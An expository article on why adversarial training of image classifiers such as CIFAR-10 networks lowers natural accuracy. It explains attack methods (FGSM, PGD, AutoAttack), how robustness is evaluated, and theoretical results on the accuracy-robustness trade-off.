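# The trade-off between natural and robust accuracy in adversarially trained image classifiers

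## What natural and robust accuracy measure, and how adversarial training works

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier, here a neural network, to assign the same class to a picture even after small, deliberately chosen changes. Networks trained this way usually classify fewer ordinary pictures correctly than they would after ordinary training. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such classifiers, provides figures for both effects on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. After ordinary training, a WideResNet-28-10 (a convolutional network 28 layers deep and ten times as wide as the basic design) classifies 94.78% of the test photographs correctly, but none of them when an attacker may alter each one slightly. After adversarial training, a network of the same design classifies 92.44% correctly without an attacker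 and 67.31% with one.

The first figure in each pair is natural accuracy (also called clean or standard accuracy), the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. The second is robust accuracy, the share it still gets right after the worst change the attacker is allowed to make to each image.

The 2.3-point drop in that comparison is smaller than usual because the second network also trained on 20 million synthetic images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2018) introduced adversarial training in its present form. With the same data and network, adversarial training lowered natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network was 45.8% accurate under the strongest attack the paper tested.

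### What the attacker may do

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier's input is a list of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of the same length. The usual measure of its size is the L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest single change in the list. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compare it to a budget that lets every pixel change by up to a set limit, with no limit on how many pixels change. Most work on CIFAR-10 sets this perturbation budget, ε, at 8/255 of the full range, so a colour value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. An adversarial example is an image changed within the budget so that the classifier mislabels it.

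In *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain that researchers chose such limits so that the image's true label should stay the same. They also concede that resisting such small perturbations is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

Changes of 3% look too small to matter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why they do, using a classifier that only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the small effects accumulate instead of cancelling. The total shifts by ε·n·m, where n is the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, that comes to about 96 times the average weight. Neural networks, they argued, are close enough to linear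 for the same trick to work, and it yields an attack that needs only one gradient calculation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. L is the loss, which increases as the network gives the correct label less probability. The sign of the gradient indicates whether raising or lowering each colour value increases the loss.

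Other attacks search longer for a small perturbation. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) repeatedly replaces the classifier with a linear approximation and steps to the nearest class boundary until the label changes. Its perturbations averaged about a fifth of the size of FGSM's. The Carlini–Wagner attacks use numerical optimisation to find a small perturbation that raises a wrong class's score above the correct one's.

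### One step of adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on ordinary MNIST images (handwritten digits) and on versions altered by their own attack, FGSM, giving equal weight to the loss on each. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, so adversarial training does not always reduce natural accuracy.

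Mądry and colleagues used a stronger attack and stated the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation within the budget that maximizes the loss on a given image. Training then chooses weights to minimize the average of these worst-case losses, which is the outer minimum. This objective has no separate term for unaltered images, though some later objectives, such as TRADES, add one.

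Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which amounts to FGSM in small repeated steps. With Mądry and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10, the program first draws a batch of images and shifts each one to a random point within its budget. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every colour value by 2, on the 0–255 scale, in the direction that raises the loss. Any value now more than 8 away from the original goes back to the limit, which is the "projection" in the name. The program makes seven such moves, each following the rule

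$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

with α = 2 and Π standing for the projection. Take a colour value of 120 whose random start is 117, and suppose that raising it always raises the loss. It passes through 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127 and spends the last two steps at 128, because anything higher lies outside the budget.

The program updates the weights θ only after the attack finishes. It computes the loss on the perturbed images, using their original labels, and takes one ordinary gradient step to lower it. The next time the same images are used, the attack starts over against the updated network. Each update takes seven gradient calculations for the attack and one for the weights, so adversarial training requires roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

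Such a step may not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst perturbation changes when the weights do. Danskin's theorem guarantees that it does if the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact, but neither condition holds for these networks. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead. The loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. When they started PGD from 100,000 random points around a single image, the final losses were close together, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much worse perturbations. This has held up fairly well for their own network, but PGD greatly overestimated the robust accuracy of many other defences.

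### Why a measured figure is an upper bound

The definition of robust accuracy covers every perturbation within the budget, but no experiment can try them all. In practice, an image counts as robustly classified if the attacks fail to find a perturbation that causes a misclassification (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*). A stronger attack might find one, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Computing the true value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks.

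Measured robustness can depend greatly on the attack used to test it. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded against it on 100% of the images.

A certified method proves for a given image that no perturbation within the budget changes the predicted label. An image may still be robust when the proof fails, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and often a very loose one. RobustBench has one entry where this bound nearly meets the upper bound from attacks, a five-layer network trained with certification in mind. Its certified robust accuracy is 32.24%, and its accuracy under the standard attacks is 32.64%. Its natural accuracy is only 44.73%.

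Those standard attacks are AutoAttack, a set that Croce and Hein assembled in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) because researchers kept overestimating the robustness of their own defences. Croce and Hein blamed ordinary PGD's fixed step size and its usual cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability of almost 1, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying the network's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any classification. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 79.67% accuracy under their improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but 40.22% under the full set of attacks.

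AutoAttack consists of four attacks with fixed settings:

- PGD with automatically adjusted steps, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm on a loss made from a ratio of score differences, which rescaling leaves unchanged;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. The model from Mądry and colleagues dropped by only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

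RobustBench applies AutoAttack to every entry at a fixed budget, and its maintainers run the test themselves. They accept only classifiers on which the test is informative. The gradient with respect to the input must generally be non-zero, the same image must always produce the same output, and classification must not involve an optimisation loop. These rules exclude some defences that may be good, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible bias.

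AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples even when a model follows the rules. For one model with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, AutoAttack gave 18.5%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered this to 7.4%. Square Attack had already been much more successful than the gradient-based attacks on that model, a sign that the gradients were misleading. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack's advantage exceeds 0.2 points. The leaderboard also has a column for the best known robust accuracy, which includes results from attacks designed for a particular defence. One entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% under such an attack.

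### Three checks on a reported result

Robust accuracy cannot exceed natural accuracy on the same images, because the attacker may leave an image unchanged. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier gets 20% of the images wrong, an attack doesn't need to change those at all. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out in its account of DeepFool that pushing a misclassified image over the nearest boundary may correct the error. Evaluation code that perturbs misclassified images anyway can then wrongly count them as correctly classified under attack.

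Robust accuracy is calculated over all test images, including those the classifier gets wrong without an attack. In a worked example from the documentation of the RobustBench software, the classifier gets 46 of 50 images right, a natural accuracy of 92%. The attack succeeds on 19 of those 46, which leaves 27, so the robust accuracy is 27 out of 50, or 54%. Dividing by 46 would wrongly give 59%.

An attack must also account for any randomness in the defence. Some defences randomly transform the image before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be of little use against the next. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) addresses this by averaging the gradient over many draws, so that the attack works against the classifier's average behaviour. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack averaged 20 gradients per step against three randomised classifiers with published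 robust accuracies of 51.5%, 52.8% and 40.8%, and they measured 45.6%, 26.3% and 18.2%. Some of that drop is probably because AutoAttack is stronger in other respects, but a robust accuracy for a randomised defence is weak evidence of robustness if the attack treated the defence as fixed.

One-step attacks such as FGSM overstate robustness. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Networks trained on FGSM examples at a similar budget overfit to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and have no robustness to PGD. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends testing attack code by checking that iterative attacks do no worse than one-step attacks and that an attack's success rate does not fall as the budget grows. An attack that fails either check is probably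 faulty.

Robust accuracy also depends on which network the attacker uses to compute the perturbations. The Mądry network's accuracy was 64.2% against seven-step PGD perturbations computed on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% against those computed on an ordinarily trained copy. RobustBench measures robust accuracy against an attacker with full knowledge of the model, which is harder to defend against.

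### The trade-off frontier

Every classifier can be plotted as a point, with natural accuracy on one axis and robust accuracy on the other. If the data, network and amount of computation are fixed and only the training recipe varies, only some pairs of accuracies are achievable. The trade-off frontier is the edge of this achievable region, where no change of recipe raises one accuracy without lowering the other. The numbers below are invented.

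| Classifier | Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Smaller budget during training, well tuned | 90% | 44% |
| B | Full budget, well tuned | 86% | 50% |
| C | Full budget, poor learning rate | 83% | 45% |
| D | Full budget, well tuned, ten times the images | 90% | 55% |

Suppose that A and B lie on the frontier for the original data. Moving along the frontier from A to B raises robust accuracy by 6 points and lowers natural accuracy by 4. D lies beyond that frontier because the extra images moved it outward. No setting could reach D's 90% natural and 55% robust accuracy with the original data alone. C lies inside the original frontier. Correcting its learning rate turns it into B and raises both accuracies, by 3 and 5 points, but doesn't move the frontier.

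The improvements from C to B and from B to D look alike because both accuracies rise by similar amounts in each case. They differ in how good the starting classifier was for its data and network, and the only way to find that out is to tune the baseline seriously before changing anything else. Weak attacks can also mislead. If someone tested C with FGSM alone and got 55% robust accuracy, C would appear to lie beyond the frontier through A and B, even though the classifier was no better.

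Real comparisons often mix these movements. The two WideResNet-28-10 networks on RobustBench differ in both training method and data, and Croce and colleagues report that extra data clearly improves both natural and robust accuracy. The 2.3-point difference in the networks' natural accuracy is therefore the loss that remains after the frontier has moved. Mądry and colleagues held the data and network fixed, so their 7.9-point loss in natural accuracy is closer to the size of the trade-off itself, although nobody has shown that their network was on the frontier either.

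## Proofs that some data force a choice between the two accuracies

A better training method might recover some of the 7.9 points of natural accuracy that Mądry and colleagues' network lost, but it could not recover all of them if no classifier can be best on both measures for the data. Researchers have proved that no such classifier exists for some simple data distributions. The proofs compare the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible natural error for a distribution, with the robust optimum, which has the lowest possible robust error. If no single classifier is both, neither more data nor a larger network can remove the trade-off. Whether this applies to photographs depends on the assumptions behind each proof.

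### One strong feature and many weak ones

The best-known example comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

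The strong feature, x₁, matches the label with probability p. Each of the d weak features is normally distributed with mean η times the label and standard deviation 1.

When p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.01. The mean stays at 0.03, which is now three standard deviations to the correct side of zero, so a classifier that outputs the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time.

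An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature, which turns its mean from 0.03y into −0.03y. The mean of their average is then three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and the same classifier is right only about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attacker. Tsipras and colleagues call the weak features non-robust because they help predict the label, but a perturbation within the budget can reverse their correlation with it.

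Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't help much. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with natural accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker with a budget of 2η or more. For p = 0.95 the fraction equals 19, so δ = 0.01 gives a cap of 19%.

| Natural accuracy is at least | Robust accuracy is at most |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
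| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The proof relies on the attack giving one class's weak features exactly the distribution that the other class's weak features have without an attack. Suppose the strong feature indicates +1 and the weak features indicate −1. Without an attack, they disagree because the strong feature is wrong, so the label is −1, whereas under attack they disagree because the attacker has reversed the weak features, so the label is +1. The classifier receives the same kind of input in both cases and has to treat it the same way.

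Let v be the share of conflicts in which the classifier follows the strong feature. Conflicts make up 5% of unaltered inputs, and following the strong feature is a mistake in all of them, so the natural error is at least 0.05v. A natural error of 1% therefore limits v to at most 20%. Under attack, conflicts make up 95% of inputs, and the classifier gets them right only by following the strong feature. It therefore classifies at most 0.95 × 20% = 19% of attacked inputs correctly this way. In the other 5% of attacked inputs, all the features point to the wrong label. A classifier could get these right only by predicting the opposite of what all its features indicate, but it would then misclassify the 95% of unaltered inputs in which all the features are correct.

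The argument does not involve a training set, so the cap applies even to a classifier chosen with full knowledge of the distribution, which is the most that infinite data could provide. With the values above, the Bayes classifier has a natural accuracy of about 99.95%, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed about 1%. Extra data would only bring ordinary training closer to that classifier. In other models, which the next section covers, enough data does give high accuracy of both kinds. The theorem also applies to classifiers of every form, although Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, describe it as a result about linear classifiers.

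A second theorem concerns linear classifiers and connects the example to adversarial training. When η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, ordinary training of a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) gives natural accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%. Training it on the worst-case loss instead makes both accuracies equal to p. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to the correct label's score on average but lets the attacker subtract ε, so adversarial training, working as intended, sets that weight to zero and thereby lowers natural accuracy.

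The two accuracies conflict because the attack budget is larger than the useful signal in each weak feature and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. With a budget of 0.01, a third of η, the averaging classifier would keep 97.7% accuracy under attack and beat the strong feature on both natural and robust accuracy. If the strong feature were always right (p = 1), it alone would give perfect accuracy with or without an attack.

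Nobody knows the equivalent of p for photographs. People seem to recognise objects accurately without being fooled by tiny changes, which suggests that robust features could be nearly sufficient. Tsipras and colleagues respond that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. They add that networks might depend on such patterns even if a perfect robust classifier exists, but this is a conjecture about training that does not follow from the theorem.

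As the example would suggest, the natural accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks fell from 92.20% with ordinary training to 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57% with adversarial training at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, respectively. At 8/255, using unaltered images for half of each batch raised natural accuracy only to 84.72%, so the lack of a natural term in the training objective explains at most part of the drop. But too little data or an unsuitable network could also produce this pattern.

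### Conflict without noise

Every feature in that example is noisy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, constructed a conflict in which the input determines the label completely. They began by splitting the robust error into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

R_nat is the natural error. R_bdy, the boundary error, is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across. Mądry and colleagues' network had 87.3% natural and 45.8% robust accuracy. Its natural error of 12.7% and boundary error of 41.5% add up to its robust error of 54.2%. The equation holds for every classifier and does not by itself imply a trade-off, because both errors could be zero. It is the basis of TRADES, a training objective from the same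 paper with a separate term for each error.

In the example, the input is a single number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Stripes of width ε alternate between the two labels. With ε = 0.1, numbers from 0 to 0.1 are negative, those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on through ten stripes. The Bayes classifier reproduces the stripes, so its natural error is zero. But every number lies within 0.1 of a stripe with the other label, so the attacker always succeeds and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always outputs "positive" has a natural error of 50% and the same robust error, because no perturbation changes its output.

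No classifier has a lower robust error than that. Take any number in a negative stripe and the number 0.1 above it, which is in a positive stripe. The attacker can move both to the point halfway between them. The classifier must give both the same label there, so it gets at least one wrong.

The classes in this example do not overlap, and the conflict arises only because the budget is as wide as the stripes. If the stripes stay 0.1 wide but the budget shrinks to 0.02, the attacker can defeat the Bayes classifier only within 0.02 of the nine boundaries between stripes, which is 36% of the inputs. Pairing numbers across each boundary, as before, proves that every other classifier also has a robust error of at least 36%. The Bayes classifier then has the best possible natural and robust accuracy, so a large robust error alone does not establish a trade-off.

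Whether photographs force a choice between natural and robust accuracy depends on how far apart differently labelled images are. If every two such images differed by more than 2ε, some classifier would have perfect natural and robust accuracy. Researchers have to measure these distances in photographs, because they can't be inferred from the stripes.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned the pairing argument into a formula for any two equally common classes. They paired the inputs of one class with those of the other so that the attacker could make the two inputs identical in as many pairs as possible. The lowest robust error any classifier can have is half the share of pairs in which the attacker can do this.

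They applied this to MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The gap between the networks' robust error and the theoretical minimum widened as the budget grew, especially on CIFAR-10, so close pairs in the dataset did not force most of the networks' errors at the larger budgets. But the calculation covers only the images in the dataset, and the full range of possible photographs may contain more close pairs. It also does not give the natural accuracy of a classifier that reaches the minimum.

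### Overlapping classes of unequal size

Many proofs use Gaussian mixtures, in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points around its own mean. The clouds overlap, so even the Bayes classifier makes mistakes. Overlap raises both natural and robust error, but it doesn't always force a choice between reducing one and reducing the other.

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, found the exact robust optimum for two classes with means +μ and −μ and the same noise in every direction. Their attacker can move a point by a distance of up to ε, measured as ordinary straight-line length (the L2 norm). If the positive class makes up a share π of the data and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the robust optimum outputs

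$$\text{sign}\Big( x^\top \mu \,\big(1 - \varepsilon/\|\mu\|\big) - q/2 \Big), \qquad q = \ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

provided that ε is smaller than the length of μ. Setting ε to zero gives the Bayes classifier. The attack has the same effect as moving the two means towards each other by ε each, which makes the input weaker evidence about the label. The class proportions, represented by q, then have more influence on the output.

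If the classes are equally common, q is zero and the factor containing ε has no effect on the sign. The Bayes classifier is then also the robust optimum, even though the classes overlap. If one class is rarer, the boundary moves towards the rare class's mean and a trade-off appears. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with a mean of length 1, a positive class of 20% and a budget of 0.5. Their formulas give these accuracies:

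| Classifier | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Positive inputs classified correctly without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 88.8% | 79.2% | 62% |
| Robust optimum | 86.3% | 81.4% | 35% |

Raising robust accuracy by 2.2 points lowers natural accuracy by 2.5 points. Natural accuracy falls on the rare class but rises on the common class.

These two classifiers are the ends of the true frontier for this distribution. Dobriban and colleagues proved that for any classifier, including a deep network, there is a linear one whose natural and robust accuracy are both at least as high. Their proof uses the fact that, among all regions containing a given share of the points in a Gaussian cloud, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the fewest points when it expands by ε in all directions. An attacker can therefore push the fewest points across a flat boundary.

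The Bayes classifier's error usually falls as one class becomes more common, since guessing gets easier. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, proved that the robust optimum's natural error can rise instead. For a single feature with means +1 and −1 and an attack budget of 0.8, changing the class split from 50:50 to 40:60 lowers the Bayes classifier's natural error from 15.9% to 15.4% but raises the robust optimum's from 15.9% to 21.5%. The attack removes most of the evidence in the feature, so even a slight imbalance moves the robust optimum's decision boundary a long way.

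CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so unequal class sizes cannot explain its trade-off. But with equal class sizes, the classifiers that maximize natural and robust accuracy are guaranteed to agree only when there are two classes. Dobriban and colleagues also studied three classes whose means lie on a line, so that the middle class occupies a strip between the other two. If the strip is narrower than 2ε, the attacker can move every point in it across an edge, so the classifier loses no robust accuracy by never predicting the middle class. Never predicting it sometimes improves robust accuracy even when the strip is wider.

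Suppose that three equally common Gaussian classes on a line have means −1, 0 and 1, and the budget is 0.3. The Bayes classifier has 58.9% natural and 43.9% robust accuracy, while a classifier that never outputs the middle class has 56.1% natural and 50.5% robust accuracy. The two accuracies conflict here because the middle class lies between two others and the budget is large compared with the space between the classes. The proof does not show whether any class of photographs is in that position, because photographs don't lie on a line and their classes are not Gaussian.

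It is also unclear how much photograph classes overlap. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) estimates the Bayes error of Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 at 3.1% to 5.2%, and the unavoidable error in certified robust accuracy at 25.0% to 32.7%, even though the CIFAR-10 budget is only 2/255. These figures depend on estimating the whole data distribution from a limited set of images. An unavoidable error of 32.7% would cap robust accuracy at 67.3%, but a network on RobustBench has already reached 67.31% under AutoAttack at four times that CIFAR-10 budget. AutoAttack may have missed some adversarial examples, but the comparison is a reason to treat the estimates with caution. Even if they are correct, they do not show that reaching the limit on robust accuracy would lower natural accuracy.

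### Features of unequal strength

Natural and robust accuracy usually conflict even for two equally common Gaussian classes when the attack has an L-infinity budget, as in most CIFAR-10 experiments. Dobriban and colleagues proved that, when features are independent and equally noisy, the linear classifier with the best robust accuracy weights each feature in proportion to its mean after reducing the mean's size by ε. A feature whose mean is smaller than ε gets no weight, like the weak features in the example from Tsipras and colleagues.

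Bhagoji and colleagues trace the conflict to a mismatch between the attacker's distance measure and the shape of the data. When the noise in the data is equal in all directions, an attacker limited by straight-line (L2) distance weakens every feature in proportion to its strength, so the classifier's best direction stays the same. An L-infinity attacker subtracts the same amount from every feature, which removes a larger share of the weak ones.

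Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues worked out exactly when the conflict disappears for two equally common classes. If the noise in different features is independent, the conflict disappears only when all the features that carry signal have means of the same size, and that size is at least ε. They call this degree of symmetry "unimaginable to hold in practice". By this standard, almost any realistic data would involve some trade-off.

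The trade-off may be very small, however. Consider two features with means of 2 and 0.5, independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a budget of 0.5. The Bayes classifier uses both features and has 98.0% natural and 92.7% robust accuracy. The classifier with the highest robust accuracy uses only the stronger feature and has 97.7% natural and 93.3% robust accuracy. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues proved that for a small budget ε, the loss of natural accuracy is at most of order ε², so halving the budget cuts this bound to about a quarter. The loss also shrinks exponentially as the classes move apart.

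*Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) describes other Gaussian data for which robustness requires only a small loss of natural accuracy. A small perturbation can raise the Bayes classifier's error to nearly 50%, but projecting the inputs onto a few robust directions before classifying them prevents most of this increase. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyses a simplified version of the networks used in language models, which classifies a new input using labelled examples supplied alongside it. After adversarial training, the network's natural error can stay strictly above the Bayes error even with infinite data.

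The ε² result is consistent with the steep cap in the table above because the two apply to different budgets. For 10,000 equally weak features with means of 0.03, the ε² bound holds only for budgets up to 0.015. Tsipras and colleagues' attacker uses 0.06, enough to reverse every weak feature. Whether a budget is small therefore depends on the strength of the features the classifier needs. A change of 8/255 looks small in a photograph, but it could be large compared with the faint patterns that raise a network's accuracy from 80% to 92%.

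Morris and colleagues examined small budgets ε without assuming Gaussian classes. They allowed classifiers of any shape and required that the class densities vary smoothly near the Bayes boundary and cross there at a nonzero angle. Under these conditions, the optimal robust classifier's boundary stays within a distance of order √ε of the Bayes boundary, or of order ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth enough. The constants in these bounds depend on the data, so the theorem does not give the number of accuracy points lost at a budget of 8/255. The striped example of Zhang and colleagues does not contradict the theorem, because the width of its stripes changes with ε, whereas the theorem holds the data fixed as ε shrinks.

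Tsipras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost 12.6 points at 8/255, far more than the Gaussian results for small budgets would suggest. One possible reason is that 8/255 is a large budget for photographs by the standard of those results. Another is that practical training falls well short of the robust optimum, as Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues suggest. Even a perfect training algorithm would fall short if it had too few images or, as Preetum Nakkiran has proposed, if the classifier were too simple to be both accurate and robust.

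## Proofs that the loss comes from limited data or limited models

Even if some classifier has high natural and robust accuracy on photographs, adversarial training could fail to find it because there are too few training images, because the classifiers in use are too simple, or because the training objective requires the wrong behaviour. Researchers have proved that each of these problems can occur in simplified settings.

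### Robust accuracy needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two equally common Gaussian classes with means +θ* and −θ*, where θ* is a list of d numbers of typical size 1. The noise in each feature can be much larger, with a standard deviation σ up to a constant times d^(1/4), yet a single training example is enough for 99% natural accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is mostly noise, but across thousands of features the noise averages out and the slight agreement with θ* adds up.

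An attacker can exploit the noise in each weight as well as the signal. For d = 3,072 (as in CIFAR-10), means of +1 or −1, σ = 4 and a budget of 0.5, the classifier built from one example has a natural accuracy above 99.9% but a robust accuracy of only about 2%. Averaging 16 examples reduces the noise in each weight from 4 to 1, and both accuracies are then above 99.9%.

For moderate budgets, Schmidt and colleagues proved that a number of examples of order ε²√d is enough for 99% robust accuracy. They also proved that no learning method can do with many fewer. If the number of examples n satisfies

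$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

for a certain constant c, the expected robust error is almost 50%, no better than always naming the same class. This holds for networks of any size and for unlimited computing power. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples d, so in this model it roughly doubles the number of examples needed.

In the proof, a learner estimates θ* from n noisy examples. When n is small, the best estimate has small entries because noise dominates the sample. If every entry is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. As far as the learner can tell, the two classes then have the same distribution. The attacker uses one fixed perturbation per class, whichever classifier the learner chose.

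The theorem explains low robust accuracy better than it explains the loss of natural accuracy, because nothing in this model makes natural accuracy fall. More training examples improve both natural and robust accuracy.

The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every feature is exactly +1 or −1 and agrees with the label slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first replaces each feature with its sign, +1 or −1, removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding this step to a network greatly reduced the number of training digits it needed. On CIFAR-10 the step made no significant difference.

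Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified attacked training images almost perfectly, but it was only 47% accurate on attacked test images. The network was therefore large enough to fit the training data but failed to generalise. Additional training examples may not need labels. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) proved in *Robust Alignment* that about √d unlabelled examples can close the gap in the Gaussian model, because a classifier built from the labelled data can label them well enough.

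### Correctly labelled points that raise natural error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed how adversarial training can raise natural error. In their model, perturbations never change the correct output, the labels contain no noise, and the learner can represent the true function exactly. With infinite data, natural and robust accuracy do not conflict. They think these assumptions fit photographs better than those of the impossibility proofs, since imperceptible perturbations do not fool people and neural networks can fit even random labels.

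Their example is a regression problem with three features, in which the learner predicts a number. With illustrative values, let the true function be

$$y = 2x_1 + 0x_2 + 2x_3$$

1. The training set contains one point, (0, 0, 1), whose output is 2. Any weights with w₃ = 2 fit it. The learner picks the fitting weights with the smallest sum of squares, which are (0, 0, 2).
2. The attacker may add (1, 1, −1) to an input or subtract it. Neither changes the true output, because 2 + 0 − 2 = 0.
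3. Adding the perturbation to the training point gives (1, 1, 0), with a correct output of 2. The learner's current weights predict 0 there, so the attack succeeds.
4. The learner adds the perturbed point to the training set. The weights must now also satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 2, and the smallest ones that do are (1, 1, 2).

The true weights, (2, 0, 2), also fit both points, but their squares sum to 8, compared with 6 for (1, 1, 2). The extra point has moved the first weight from 0 to 1, closer to its true value of 2, but it has also moved the second weight from its correct value of 0 to 1.

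The effect on test error depends on how much each feature varies. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a variance of 1 for the first and 10 for the second. Before the extra point is added, the mean squared error on unaltered inputs is 2² × 1 = 4. Afterwards it is 1² × 1 + 1² × 10 = 11. The error on attacked inputs falls from 14.4 to 11, so the extra point improves robust performance but worsens natural performance, even though every label was right and the true function fitted every point.

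| Training method | Weights | Natural error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training point only | (0, 0, 2) | 4 | 14.4 |
| Training point and its perturbed copy | (1, 1, 2) | 11 | 11 |
| Robust self-training | (1.82, 0.18, 2) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| True function | (2, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 |

In general, the change in natural error is

$$L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}} = v^\top \Sigma v + 2w^\top \Sigma v$$

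where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, v is the part of the true weights that the extra points reveal, and w is the part that remains unknown. The first term is never negative and measures the benefit of the new information. The second can be negative, when fitting the new points causes errors in other directions. Here v = (1, 1, 0) and w = (1, −1, 0), so the terms are 11 and −18, and natural error rises by 7.

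The learner favours small weights equally for all features, but test error counts a mistake on the second feature ten times as heavily. If both features had the same variance, the extra point would have lowered natural error from 4 to 2. Enough data also removes the problem. With one more correctly labelled point, (1, −1, 0), only the true weights would fit.

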